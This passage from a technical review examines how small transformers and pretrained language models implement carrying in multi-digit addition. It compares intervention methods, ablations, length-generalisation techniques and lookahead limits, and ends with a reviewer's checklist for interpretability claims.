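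*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) searched for the same carry variable in the same pretrained models with a different method. DAS needs a list of question pairs, each with the answer a swap should produce, while this method needs only the possible answers and a rule for choosing between them. For 47 + 28, the possible answers are 75, with the carry, and 65, without it. The rule is that the model's preference between the answers with and without the carry on the base question should come to match its preference on the donor question.

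The method then learns a small set of directions to swap. If π is the projection onto those directions, the new vector is

h_new = πh_donor + (I − π)h_base

so everything outside the chosen directions stays as it was in the base. Training adjusts the directions until the base's probabilities for its two possible answers match the donor's own split between "with" and "without". Donors are paired with bases at random, and the model's own probabilities supply the targets. For the carry this saves less work than it might seem, because, as Muratore and Mathis acknowledge, writing down the two answers already requires solving the sum.

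They used the same number of directions as DAS and scored the results with the benchmark's own method. The table gives IIA as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the test swaps | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| The whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Directions found by DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Directions found by the new method | 38 (46) | 52 (64) |

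The new method outperforms DAS on Gemma and roughly matches it on Llama, but neither method finds anything that reliably behaves like a carry. Each result comes from a single training run, and the results still mix the two kinds of pair, so the tens-digit problem remains.

The result also depends heavily on the scoring rule. At layer 19, the new method scored 46.3 per cent when the model could write any number, and 71.3 per cent when the scoring only compared which of the two listed answers the model ranked higher. Muratore and Mathis take this to mean that the carry does move, but the model then often writes a number that is neither answer. The stricter score seems the better test because the hypothesis predicts a complete answer, and a signal that merely pushed the total up or down could pass the two-way comparison.

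In another experiment, Muratore and Mathis trained a controller to edit the vector directly, with no donor, so that the model would answer as if the carry were 0 or 1. Under free generation in Gemma, this worked for 63.7 per cent of requests, whereas swapping from a donor worked for 50.8 per cent, about the level of chance. When the choice was restricted to the two listed answers, the controller succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time. This shows real control over the answer, but a controller trained to shift the answer by ten could learn to do so without using the model's carry, if the model has one. They also warn that a swap can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable it is supposed to represent.

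### Components that cover for each other

Ablating one component at a time can miss heads that do the same job, as Quirke and colleagues found. Ablating groups of components addresses this, and if the groups are small, every combination can be tested. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured all 4,096 subsets of each set of twelve neurons studied in small pretrained language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* with Simba as the intermediate step and Scar as the answer. Patching the right twelve neurons made the model prefer the intermediate step as its answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on their own.

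Quirke and colleagues' account has 48 nodes, which is too many to test removing every subset, but there are only 1,128 pairs and 17,296 triples. Grouping nodes by their supposed job would take even fewer runs. If several nodes supply the make-carry of column 1, removing them all together should cause errors that removing each one alone does not.

Yavuz also shows why the replacement value matters. On questions about capital cities, setting twelve neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the twelve neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model depended on these neurons' output, but that output was nearly constant and showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city.

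Kruthoff's decision head should be checked in the same way, since the evidence for it comes from zeroing its output. Replacing that output with the head's output from another sum with the same carry pattern should leave the answer correct, however much the digits differ. Using its output from a sum with a different carry pattern should add or remove a carry. If both kinds of replacement leave the answer correct, the head may supply little more than a signal that is roughly the same for every sum.

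### Hypotheses too coarse to fail

Suppose we test the hypothesis that a network computes the answer digit and then writes it by swapping the whole final-layer vector at the position that predicts the digit. The donor's digit always appears, so the hypothesis gets an IIA of 1 in any network. *MIB* points out that success at this location is logically guaranteed.

More useful hypotheses can have a milder form of this problem. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe a high-level explanation as a simplified model in which each variable stands for a group of the network's detailed variables. The model has to predict the effects of interventions, but it deliberately leaves out detail. If two algorithms differ only in the omitted detail, both will pass the intervention test.

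The hypothesis that the network has a resolved carry into column 2 fits both the school method and full lookahead, so a test that swaps this carry and checks only A2 cannot distinguish them. Checking the whole answer helps only a little on random sums, because the two methods predict different answers only when the column sums to 9 and the donor's carry differs from the base's. This happens in about 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of pairs, so a network that resolves every carry separately would still score about 0.95 as an implementation of the school method. On pairs where the column always sums to 9 and the carry always changes, as when the carry from 555 + 448 is swapped into 555 + 443, the same network would score 0.

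### Does a match identify the algorithm?

Even a perfect IIA may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two algorithms built from simpler logic gates, and both reached an IIA of 1. Between them, the algorithms fitted the network in 159 ways.

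Working in the other direction, they looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one.

Coincidental matches should be less likely in an adder than in an XOR network, because XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise) and a one-bit output, while a swap in an adder has to produce one particular number out of thousands. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, which suggests that requiring more of a network reduces the number of explanations that fit. But this is an argument by analogy, and they say that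 anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

Some of the alternatives are harmless. For example, the choice between three-state carries and separate signals for make-carries and sums of 9 is largely one of notation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations can't be unique in general, because each depends on a chosen level of detail; at the most detailed level, a circuit is trivially its own explanation.

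Other alternatives, such as the school method and full lookahead, predict different answers after some swaps, so it makes sense to score both algorithms on the pairs where they disagree. A high IIA for the school method is only weak evidence for it if nobody has calculated lookahead's score on the same pairs.

Muratore and Mathis allow only linear maps between the network's vectors and the carry, because more flexible maps make a match less meaningful. An unrestricted map could compute the carry from the digits, as a probe can, and so produce a match wherever the digits are present.

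Showing that a network learned the school method rather than a rival algorithm takes more than an explanation that predicts its errors and lets us control its answers. Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to accept such an explanation, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know when an adder will fail. For claims about which algorithm the network learned, they suggest stricter requirements, such as accounting for all of the network's internal states and giving a causal reason for leaving any part out. The 48-node account by Quirke and colleagues doesn't meet that standard, because nodes outside it still affect some answers.

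A successful alignment supports only the conclusion that something in the network acts as a carry under the swaps tried so far. How strongly it supports the claim that the network uses column addition depends on which other algorithms would have given the same results under those swaps.

### A reviewer's checklist

- Compare any probe for the carry with one fitted to the raw digit embeddings. If both are perfect, the probe is not evidence that the network computes a carry.
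- Look for a patch that changes the carry and produces the exact answer predicted, with every other digit correct. "The answer changed" is not enough.
- Check that the test pairs include some where the carry changes and the answer digit doesn't, and some where the answer digit changes and the carry doesn't. Ask for separate scores.
- In sums of three or more digits, check that some pairs change the resolved carry but not the column's own make-carry.
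- Find the score for a swap that does nothing and for a swap of random directions. An IIA of 0.5 may be the floor.
- For each component declared unimportant, ask whether anyone removed it together with others that do the same job.
- For each component declared important, ask whether the effect survives when values from other questions replace the zeros.
- Write down an answer that would have contradicted the hypothesis, and check that the test could have produced it.
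- Score at least one rival exact method, such as full lookahead, on the same pairs, with enough columns that sum to 9 to separate the two.
- Check how many random starts, locations and kinds of map the researchers tried before they found the match, and whether they confirmed it on new questions.

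## Testing on numbers longer than those in training

Column addition with carries uses the same rules for numbers of any length, and longer numbers only need more columns. A network that has learned this method should therefore also be able to add numbers longer than any in its training data, which researchers call *length generalisation*. Small transformers usually can't do this without special help.

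### How much failure on longer numbers proves

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) treats this failure as proof that such networks haven't learned addition. It argues that a network trained on 16-digit numbers should be able to add numbers with 100, 1,000 or even a million digits, and that a network has completely failed to understand addition if it makes occasional errors. The second claim goes too far, because people who know the method still make slips in long sums. But such slips don't explain why a network collapses just beyond the length of its longest training example. Kruthoff concedes part of the argument in a footnote, writing that "algorithm" is not strictly the right word for the three-digit circuit, because the circuit doesn't work on longer numbers without extra training.

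A network could use column addition in some columns and not in others. A 32-bit ripple-carry adder can't add 33-bit numbers, because it has no circuit for the extra column, but it still carries in the other 32. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so its trouble with new columns could come from its position signals. If it learns a separate vector for each position, the vectors for positions beyond its longest training example get no useful training. Longer numbers also put the two digits of a column farther apart. In the zero-padded format, they are four tokens apart in a three-digit sum and seven apart in a six-digit sum.

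Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested the effect of distance by itself. They trained eight-layer decoders to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then changed the delay but kept the sequences at 256 tokens, so every position had already appeared in training. Accuracy still fell outside the trained range of delays, both with two common position encodings and with no encoding, which did best. Copying involves no arithmetic, so a network could fail on longer sums for reasons unrelated to carrying.

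Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer decoder on all 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, which include all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry-in. The model got 92 per cent of these sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero on each number, as in 049+007=0056 instead of 49+07=056, accuracy fell to 0.08 per cent. The arithmetic was the same, so a missing carry rule can't explain the drop.

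Adding the three-digit layout to the training data raised accuracy on these rewritten sums to 44 per cent, but the network still got almost no genuine three-digit sums right. One reason was that in a two-digit sum the answer's hundreds digit, A2, is always the carry out of the tens column, so a network that treats it purely as a carry signal makes no mistakes in training. Extra examples aimed at this confusion made a network prefer the true digit, while the same amount of repeated data did not. The failure on rewritten sums therefore supports the reply about positions, but the failure on genuine three-digit sums supports the original argument, because the school method treats the hundreds like any other column. However, these networks were tiny and hadn't quite mastered two-digit sums.

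### Kruthoff's networks on six-digit sums

Kruthoff trained new two-layer encoders on three-digit sums, this time with three zeros in front of each number. The correct answer in the upper three columns was always 0 during training. The trained networks got only 10 to 15 per cent of six-digit sums right.

For comparison, the table shows what some simple faulty adders would score on random pairs of numbers that total less than a million. Kruthoff's count of 89 carry patterns implies this range.

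| Method | Six-digit sums right |
|---|---|
| Ignores every carry | 5.5% |
| Carries correctly into A1 and A2, but never into A3, A4 or A5 | 16.7% |
| One-column lookahead | 83.1% |
| Two-column lookahead | 98.7% |

We would expect a score of roughly 10 to 15 per cent from a network that adds correctly in the lower three columns and seldom carries in the upper three.

One network that Kruthoff examined more closely got about 20 per cent of answers right at epoch 500 (after 500 passes through the training data), but only 2 per cent at epoch 1,000. A network that never carried in the upper columns could not have scored 20 per cent, so this one probably carried there sometimes. By epoch 1,000 it must also have been getting some base sums wrong, because it would have scored more than 2 per cent by ignoring every carry.

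At epoch 500, both layers had staircase patterns across all six columns, and one head brought in information about the column to the right. The position encoding may partly explain this, because it makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. A head that learned to pair digits seven tokens apart in the lower columns could then do the same in the upper ones.

The main text says all the parts of the carry method were in place by this point, but the appendix qualifies this. In the lower three columns, the vectors separated clearly by whether a digit should receive a carry, but in the upper three they did so only for some carry patterns. The final MLP was not yet clearly adding carries in any column. After 2,500 epochs, it was clearly adding them, but only in the lower three.

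With further training, some of the attention patterns in the upper columns broke down. Kruthoff isn't sure why. One likely factor is that 0 was always the correct digit in those columns during training, so the network could get them right without those patterns.

A few long examples can supply that reason. Kruthoff added 100 random six-digit sums to the 150,150 three-digit sums in the training data, a technique known as *priming*. This increased the data by only 0.07 per cent, yet six-digit accuracy reached 93 per cent after 1,000 epochs. A two-column lookahead would score higher, so the result doesn't show that the network can resolve long cascades. The network had hardly any long cascades to learn from, because 100 such six-digit sums contain on average only about one carry that passes through two or more columns, and the three-digit sums contain none.

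The primed network had clear staircases in all six columns, and its second layer again separated sums by whether a digit should receive a carry, but its final MLP no longer did the carrying. Removing this layer from the original three-digit networks mainly caused errors in the digits that should receive a carry. In the primed network, removing it lowered accuracy on everything except sums with carries in the upper three columns. Kruthoff concludes that the MLP now corrects the sums without carries, and that a first-layer head is important for carrying in the upper columns. Perhaps the network adds a 1 there by default and the MLP subtracts it where there is no carry. If so, removing the MLP should leave those digits one too high.

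Kruthoff still describes this as the carry method, partly because the leading direction in the MLP's weights distinguishes neurons that matter for carrying. Networks primed with 500 examples to go from three-digit numbers to ten-digit ones had similar structures. The evidence suggests that these networks use carries. But whether the last layer adds the carried 1 evidently depends on the training data, so that arrangement can't be a general account of how two-layer encoders add.

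Kruthoff also fine-tuned the unprimed network from epoch 500, training it further on 500 new six-digit sums. After 50 passes, it got 94 per cent of six-digit sums and 97 per cent of three-digit sums right. Fine-tuning took just 50 update steps, which at Kruthoff's learning rate can have moved each weight by no more than about 0.007, and this is a good reason to think the network stayed close to the original. Kruthoff's own evidence is that the norm, or overall size, of the weights changed by only 0.2 per cent, which is weaker evidence because weights can change a great deal without changing their norm.

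These results fit the idea that the network already had most of what it needed for longer sums. Fine-tuning the same network from epoch 1,000, after its attention patterns had decayed, would be a useful control. If it learned six-digit addition just as quickly, the parts present at epoch 500 would not explain the fast learning.

Decoders gained far less from priming. Even with 500 six-digit examples, Kruthoff's decoder reached only 59 per cent on six-digit sums, and it got worse at three-digit ones. This may be partly because decoders have to write the highest digit first.

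### Giving the network its columns

Researchers have also tried to help networks with longer numbers by marking which digits belong together. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* explains why a network might need this help. To write an answer digit, the network has to find the two digits in that column, which involves arithmetic on positions, such as working out where the middle of the question is. The paper's RASP-L language forbids such arithmetic. A program can compare positions or move to the next one, but it can't halve a position, because vectors that support halving for inputs of 20 tokens may not do so for inputs of 50.

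The paper predicts that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs. No such program is known for addition without column labels, and networks trained without the labels did no better than chance on sums at least five tokens longer than those in training.

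Networks generalised to longer random sums in both the plain and the reversed format when given column labels, called *index hints*, as in a5b4+a3b7. The researchers then tried sums with the longest possible cascade of carries, the 50-digit equivalent of 381 + 619 = 1000. Most reversed-format networks got these right once their training included numbers of more than 40 digits, but plain-format networks didn't generalise at all. A network that looked only a limited number of digits ahead for carries would fail in the same way. Plain-format networks did generalise when their training data contained cascades of every length equally often.

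McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, put the column information into the position signal instead. Their *Abacus embeddings* number each digit by its place within its own number. All numbers are written with their digits reversed, so the units digits share one signal, the tens digits share the next, and so on. During training, the count starts from a random value between 1 and 100, so short sums also train the signals that long sums need.

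After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, standard 16-layer networks with these embeddings averaged 92.9 per cent accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. The best variants, which also fed the input to every layer and reused some layers, reached 99.1 per cent. They could add numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length, compared with two and a half times for the best earlier method. The test sums were random, though, and a network that failed whenever a carry passed through four or more columns would get only about 0.4 per cent of random 100-digit sums wrong.

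In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time. They gave the two digits of a column and the matching answer digit the same position number. In 653 + 049 = 702, for example, the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 might all be numbered 7. They also padded the numbers with zeros and reversed the answer. One-layer networks trained on up to 10 digits could add 70-digit numbers with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Training on 20 digits extended this to 135 digits, and training on 30 extended it to 200, the longest they tested in that comparison. In the same study, networks with index hints got no further than 50 digits.

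Cho and colleagues also looked at the attention in a one-layer network with two heads. When the network wrote an answer digit, one head attended to the two digits of that column, which give the base sum. The other attended to the two digits of the column to the right and to the answer digit already written there. The look-back rule uses these same three digits. This is closer to the school method than anything in the plain-format networks, because each carry depends on the column that the network has just finished. Altering the written digit would test whether the network uses it.

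*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho and Cha, 2024) combined coupled positions with written intermediate steps to add several numbers at once. The networks added longer numbers, and more of them, at about two to three times the training range.

### What a pupil gets from the page

McLeish and colleagues note that people start a long addition by lining up the digits in columns. When a pupil writes 49 under 653 with the units aligned, the pupil can see which digits belong together. Index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling give a network the same information. They also indicate which column comes next, which the pupil finds by moving one place to the left.

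Random starting points also encourage a network to learn one rule for every column, because they give the hundreds a different label or signal each time. A network that always sees the hundreds at the same position can learn a special rule for them, as Shintani's did.

None of these aids contains a base sum or a carry, so the network still has to learn the arithmetic. Success on longer numbers is therefore good evidence that a transformer can learn a general rule for columns. But the researcher supplies the columns and, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge, must already know the structure of the task. The comparison with addition on paper is also limited, because a pupil can always add another column, while an Abacus network trained with the usual settings has no trained signal for digits beyond about the 120th.

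### Where length generalisation stood in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers understate how well transformers already handled numbers longer than those in training. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* says that earlier methods all generalize to at most two to three times the training length, but Abacus embeddings and position coupling had both exceeded six times the training length in 2024.

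More recent work has often changed the training or the architecture instead of marking the columns. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used a standard six-layer decoder with no position signals. They first trained it on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 sums one digit longer, then trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the researchers had supplied correct answers only for sums of up to 16 digits.

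By the end, the network had trained on numbers of nearly every length up to 100, so this isn't quite the test that the school method should pass. But its answers must have been very reliable one digit beyond its training range, or errors would have built up over more than 80 rounds. A learner who knew the column rule could also extend it one digit at a time, but wouldn't need to retrain at each step.

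*Looped* transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, seem well suited to column addition, which repeats the same step for each column. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extends the RASP-L account to programs with repeated steps and gives such a program for addition. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (June 2026) trained looped transformers on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60 digits. It notes that ordinary transformers still do poorly on longer binary sums unless they have index hints.

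In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) passed the network's final state at each token on to the next token, so a carry could in principle travel through any number of columns. Addition was one of their six tasks, but they emphasise the gains on parity, modular arithmetic and tracking permutations.

Systems other than transformers have added the longest numbers. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained a small recurrent network that reads and writes one cell of a grid at a time. It learned from step-by-step traces of 225 decimal sums with numbers of up to three digits. The best version made no errors on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, at which point the researchers ran out of memory. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports success with 5,000 digits, although results varied with the training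 schedule.

These traces, like scratchpads, show the network every step, so they supply much of the method, but they don't fully determine it. *Differentiable Exact Learning* constructs spurious controllers for binary addition that reproduce every training trace. A network could therefore reproduce every step of its short training sums correctly and still have learned a rule that fails on other numbers.

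## Repeating the tests on pretrained language models

A pretrained language model has dozens of layers, so it should be deep enough to resolve long cascades of carries, unlike a one-layer adder. But sums make up a tiny share of the general text it learns from, and it can predict nearly all of that text well without ever resolving a long cascade. Comparing it with the small adders therefore gives some idea of what specialised training contributes. The models tested so far date from 2023 to 2025, and the strongest current ones may add differently.

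### Staircases in three 7B models

Kruthoff gave 1,000 four-digit sums to three models with about 7 billion parameters each, searched their attention for staircase patterns, and then removed a pair of heads that showed them.

| Model | Sums right | Heads with at least part of a staircase | Sums right without the main pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 33% | 164 | 17% |
| Llemma 7B | 87% | 190 | 30% |
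| Zephyr 7B | 85% | 239 | 34–35% |

Each model has 1,024 heads, so between 16 and 23 per cent of them showed the staircase pattern. Kruthoff tried removing pairs of heads from the eight that showed it most often, until removing one pair lowered accuracy. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that a head matters. The ablations are also weak evidence about carrying, because any method that works on digits has to combine them.

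The more relevant evidence comes from Llemma, a model trained on mathematics. From about layer 15, its internal vectors separate by whether a column sums to 10 or more, and later layers regroup them by whether the answer digit needs a carry. The two-layer adders did the same things in the same order. Kruthoff calls this suggestive, which seems right because the evidence for carrying in Llemma comes from plots of its vectors.

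### Digits inside whole-number tokens

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that Llama 3 8B represents the separate digits of a number, which column addition requires, even though it reads every number up to 999 as a single token. They trained probes that place each digit on a circle, with digit t at the angle 2πt/10. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, which reads one digit per token. Probes for the number's whole value succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

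To test whether Llama uses these digit representations, researchers gave it questions such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated the representation of one digit by half a turn, which should change 375 to 325. Llama gave the exact number they expected in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, and about half its answers were close. It evidently uses the digit representations, though perhaps along with others.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that add each column. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, selecting the MLP neurons whose activity best distinguished digit pairs in one column. They copied those neurons' activity from one sum into another. For example, copying the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, these swaps produced the intended number 51 per cent of the time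 for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 69 per cent for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70B model, at 15 to 34 per cent.

None of those sums involved a carry. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the neurons also supplied the carry, the answer would be 582, but the swap mostly favoured 572. The researchers concluded that other components handle carries.

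The small adders might give the same result as Llama. In the networks of Quirke and colleagues, different nodes compute base sums and carries, so changing only a base-sum node should also leave the old carry in place. The test shows that these neurons don't supply most of the carry, but Llama may still have a carry elsewhere.

### How far ahead the models look

The strongest evidence against exact carrying comes from sums where the next column totals 9. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argue that Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 look only one column ahead for a carry, even fewer than the one-layer adders do.

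Their example is 147 + 255 = 402. A model that writes the hundreds digit first has to choose between 3 and 4. The tens digits sum to 9, so the right choice depends on whether the units carry, and a model that looks only one column ahead can't determine that.

The researchers sorted three-digit sums into five carry patterns, with 100 sums of each. Mistral and the two Gemma models made most of their errors in the hundreds digit when the tens summed to 9, both with a carry from the units (246 + 155) and without one (256 + 142). Llama 3 writes three digits at a time, so the researchers tested it on six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where the hundreds sum to 9 and a carry from the tens makes them carry into the first group of three. Its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply, as did the 70B model's.

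The digits a model writes after a wrong first digit also give evidence about how it adds. When it wrongly starts the answer to 246 + 155 (401) with a 3, it tends to write 391. When it wrongly starts the answer to 256 + 142 (398) with a 4, it tends to write 400. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model picks later digits that keep its answer numerically close to the true one. This fits both cases better than the idea that the model infers from its first digit whether the tens produced a carry, which would explain 391 but would give 408 instead of 400. Neither the school method nor full lookahead picks digits by closeness to the true answer.

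However, at least one of the models looks ahead more than one column. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a one-column lookahead would get the hundreds digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, the tens column sums to 9 one time in ten. The carry then depends on the units column, so a one-column lookahead would be right at most about 95 per cent of the time overall. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8 per cent. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that it tends to carry when the tens digits sum to 9, but always carrying would be right in only 45 per cent of those cases. To reach 98.8 per cent, Gemma must get at least 88 per cent of them right, so it must be using the units column.

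Their probing results don't rule this out. When Mistral and Gemma were writing the hundreds digit, probes recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24 per cent of the time. The researchers took this to mean that the models don't use the units. But the units affect the hundreds digit only through whether they produce a carry, and a probe with only that information would get the units digit right 19 per cent of the time.

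Kruthoff's error counts also suggest a somewhat longer lookahead. About 64 per cent of Llemma's mistakes and 74 per cent of Zephyr's involved carrying, or roughly 8 and 11 per cent of all the sums. Both rates are below the roughly 14 per cent of four-digit sums in which a one-column lookahead with random guessing would get a carry wrong.

Sums of several numbers are weaker evidence for the limit than they seem. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, so a tens total ending in 7, 8 or 9 doesn't determine the carry into the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues put the accuracy limit for four numbers at 88 per cent, assuming that a model guesses evenly between the two possible carries in every such case. But in some cases one carry is much more likely than the other. A tens total of 27 reaches 30 only if the carry from the units is 3, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. A model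 that looked one column ahead and chose the more likely carry would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The models scored no higher than the 88 per cent limit, so something besides a short lookahead must have lowered their accuracy.

### Estimating the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different explanation, based on Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity from all the lower columns and rounds it down to get the carry. If S_i is the sum of the digits in column i, the quantity for column i is

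Φ_i = S_{i−1}/10 + S_{i−2}/100 + S_{i−3}/1000 + …

For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, this is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Without noise, the method would be exact. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen's off-by-one errors were concentrated where Φ is close to a whole number, which is the pattern that a random error of about 0.05 in the model's estimate would produce.

A one-column lookahead would also put most errors near whole numbers, so that pattern doesn't distinguish the two accounts, but sorting two-number sums by their units column could. The table applies both accounts to the hundreds digit, using the noise level from Qwen.

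| Sum | Φ for the hundreds | Error rate, one-column lookahead | Error rate, noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 + 251 = 392 | 0.92 | 50% | 5% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149 + 259 = 408 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 + 250 = 400 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

The noise may well be smaller in short sums, but the order of difficulty should stay the same. A noisy estimate would also explain how a model could get partial information from the units, as Gemma-2-9B seems to do.

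Such an estimate would fail on long cascades. For the leading digit of 55555 + 44448, Φ is 1.00003, and for 55555 + 44443 it is 0.99998. An estimate with an error of 0.05 can't distinguish the two. The school method avoids this problem because each carry becomes exactly 0 or 1 before it passes to the next column.

Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry. In the final layer, they pushed vectors from the average for "answer digit 4, carry 1" towards the average for "answer digit 5, carry 2", and the model's output changed from 4 to 5. But those averages also differ in the answer digit, so the push may have changed the digit without involving a carry. The *MIB* carry test has the same problem.

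Their probes suggest that carries cause more errors than column sums. Combining the column sum read by a probe with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent when combining the true column sum with the carry read by a probe.

### Adding without a carry

Some proposed mechanisms don't need a separate carry. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that Lindsey and colleagues found two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out the exact units digit. Together these can determine the answer, because different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. For 47 + 38, the units digit must be 5, and if the estimate is 82, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85. The tens digit includes the carry, although neither pathway had to compute separately whether there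 was one.

The same source describes work by Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that language models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of one algorithm. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result that is between 200 and 290 or that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

These heuristics may be closer to column addition than they sound. When Baeumel and colleagues examined the most selective neurons in their digit circuits, they found one in the units circuit that responds to even results and one in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999. Each neuron's response depends only on the digit its circuit handles. Together, such neurons could add each column, but they would still need some way to include carries. The researchers describe this analysis as preliminary.

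### Changing a carry without disturbing the rest

In the November 2026 study of Olmo-3-7B, Dalton notes that earlier work on pretrained models had found no circuit or representation that could change an answer digit correctly, update the resulting carry and preserve the rest of the calculation. Most of that earlier work didn't include sums with carries.

The nearest result is a test of Gemma-2-9B in *The Lookahead Limitation*. The test copied the activity of tens-column neurons from 347 + 482, which carries into the hundreds, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of a 5 in the hundreds fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of a 6 rose by 48.8. This is good evidence that the neurons supply a make-carry. But the test covered only the hundreds digit, so it doesn't show whether the digits after it would change correctly.

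Probes have produced more impressive figures. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes could read successive stages of addition from a model's internal vectors, typically with about 95 per cent accuracy at the best layer. Dalton points out that the paper doesn't show that the model uses the carries the probes detect.

Dalton's own probes were much less accurate. At the end of the question, they identified incoming carries 71 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for always choosing the more common value. Moving the vectors along the probe's direction had no more effect on the answer than moving them in random directions. Since the swaps also failed, no carry variable has been demonstrated in Olmo.

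### What specialised training adds

Satariyan and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which in large pretrained models "never forced a systematic carry". This seems the most likely main reason. Quirke and colleagues, by contrast, included cascading carries throughout the training of their small networks.

Dalton's results show one way a model can do well on cascades without a general method. Olmo was most accurate, at 97 to 100 per cent, on sums where a carry passes across every column. It did worst, at 66 to 74 per cent, on sums whose digit patterns suggest carries but contain no long chain. A search of its public post-training data found only one of the four-digit test sums, 9999 + 1 = 10000. Perhaps the model has learned what rows of 9s usually turn into. Training it further on balanced carry patterns and then repeating the internal tests would check more directly how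 much the data matters.

Tokenisation probably matters less. Levy and Geva found that models with either kind of number token represent digits separately, and both kinds of model had trouble when a carry had to pass through a 9.

The formats that help small networks learn didn't help Olmo. When Dalton asked for reversed answers, the final version's accuracy fell from 85.9 to 56.9 per cent, and with separators between the digits of the question it fell to 56.3. The sums differed between formats, but that probably doesn't explain such large drops. A model trained mostly on ordinary sums may never have learned the look-back rule that a reversed answer allows.

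Pretrained models can also write out their working, which reduces the need to resolve carries internally. Dalton compared three successive versions of Olmo on questions they completed both with and without written steps. Only the final version, after reinforcement learning, improved significantly with written steps, from 86.9 to 93.1 per cent. Its gain wasn't significantly larger than the first version's, so the comparison doesn't show that the later training made written steps more useful. But all three versions benefited most from the final version's working.

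Dalton then blocked the model's attention to parts of this working. Blocking the statement that used a carry changed the corresponding answer digit about as often as blocking a random statement. Blocking both that statement and the one just before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, caused more errors in the final version than blocking two random statements. Other digits changed too, so the missing carry may not be the only cause. Still, if the model can read a carry back from its own text, changing a few internal vectors may not change the answer.
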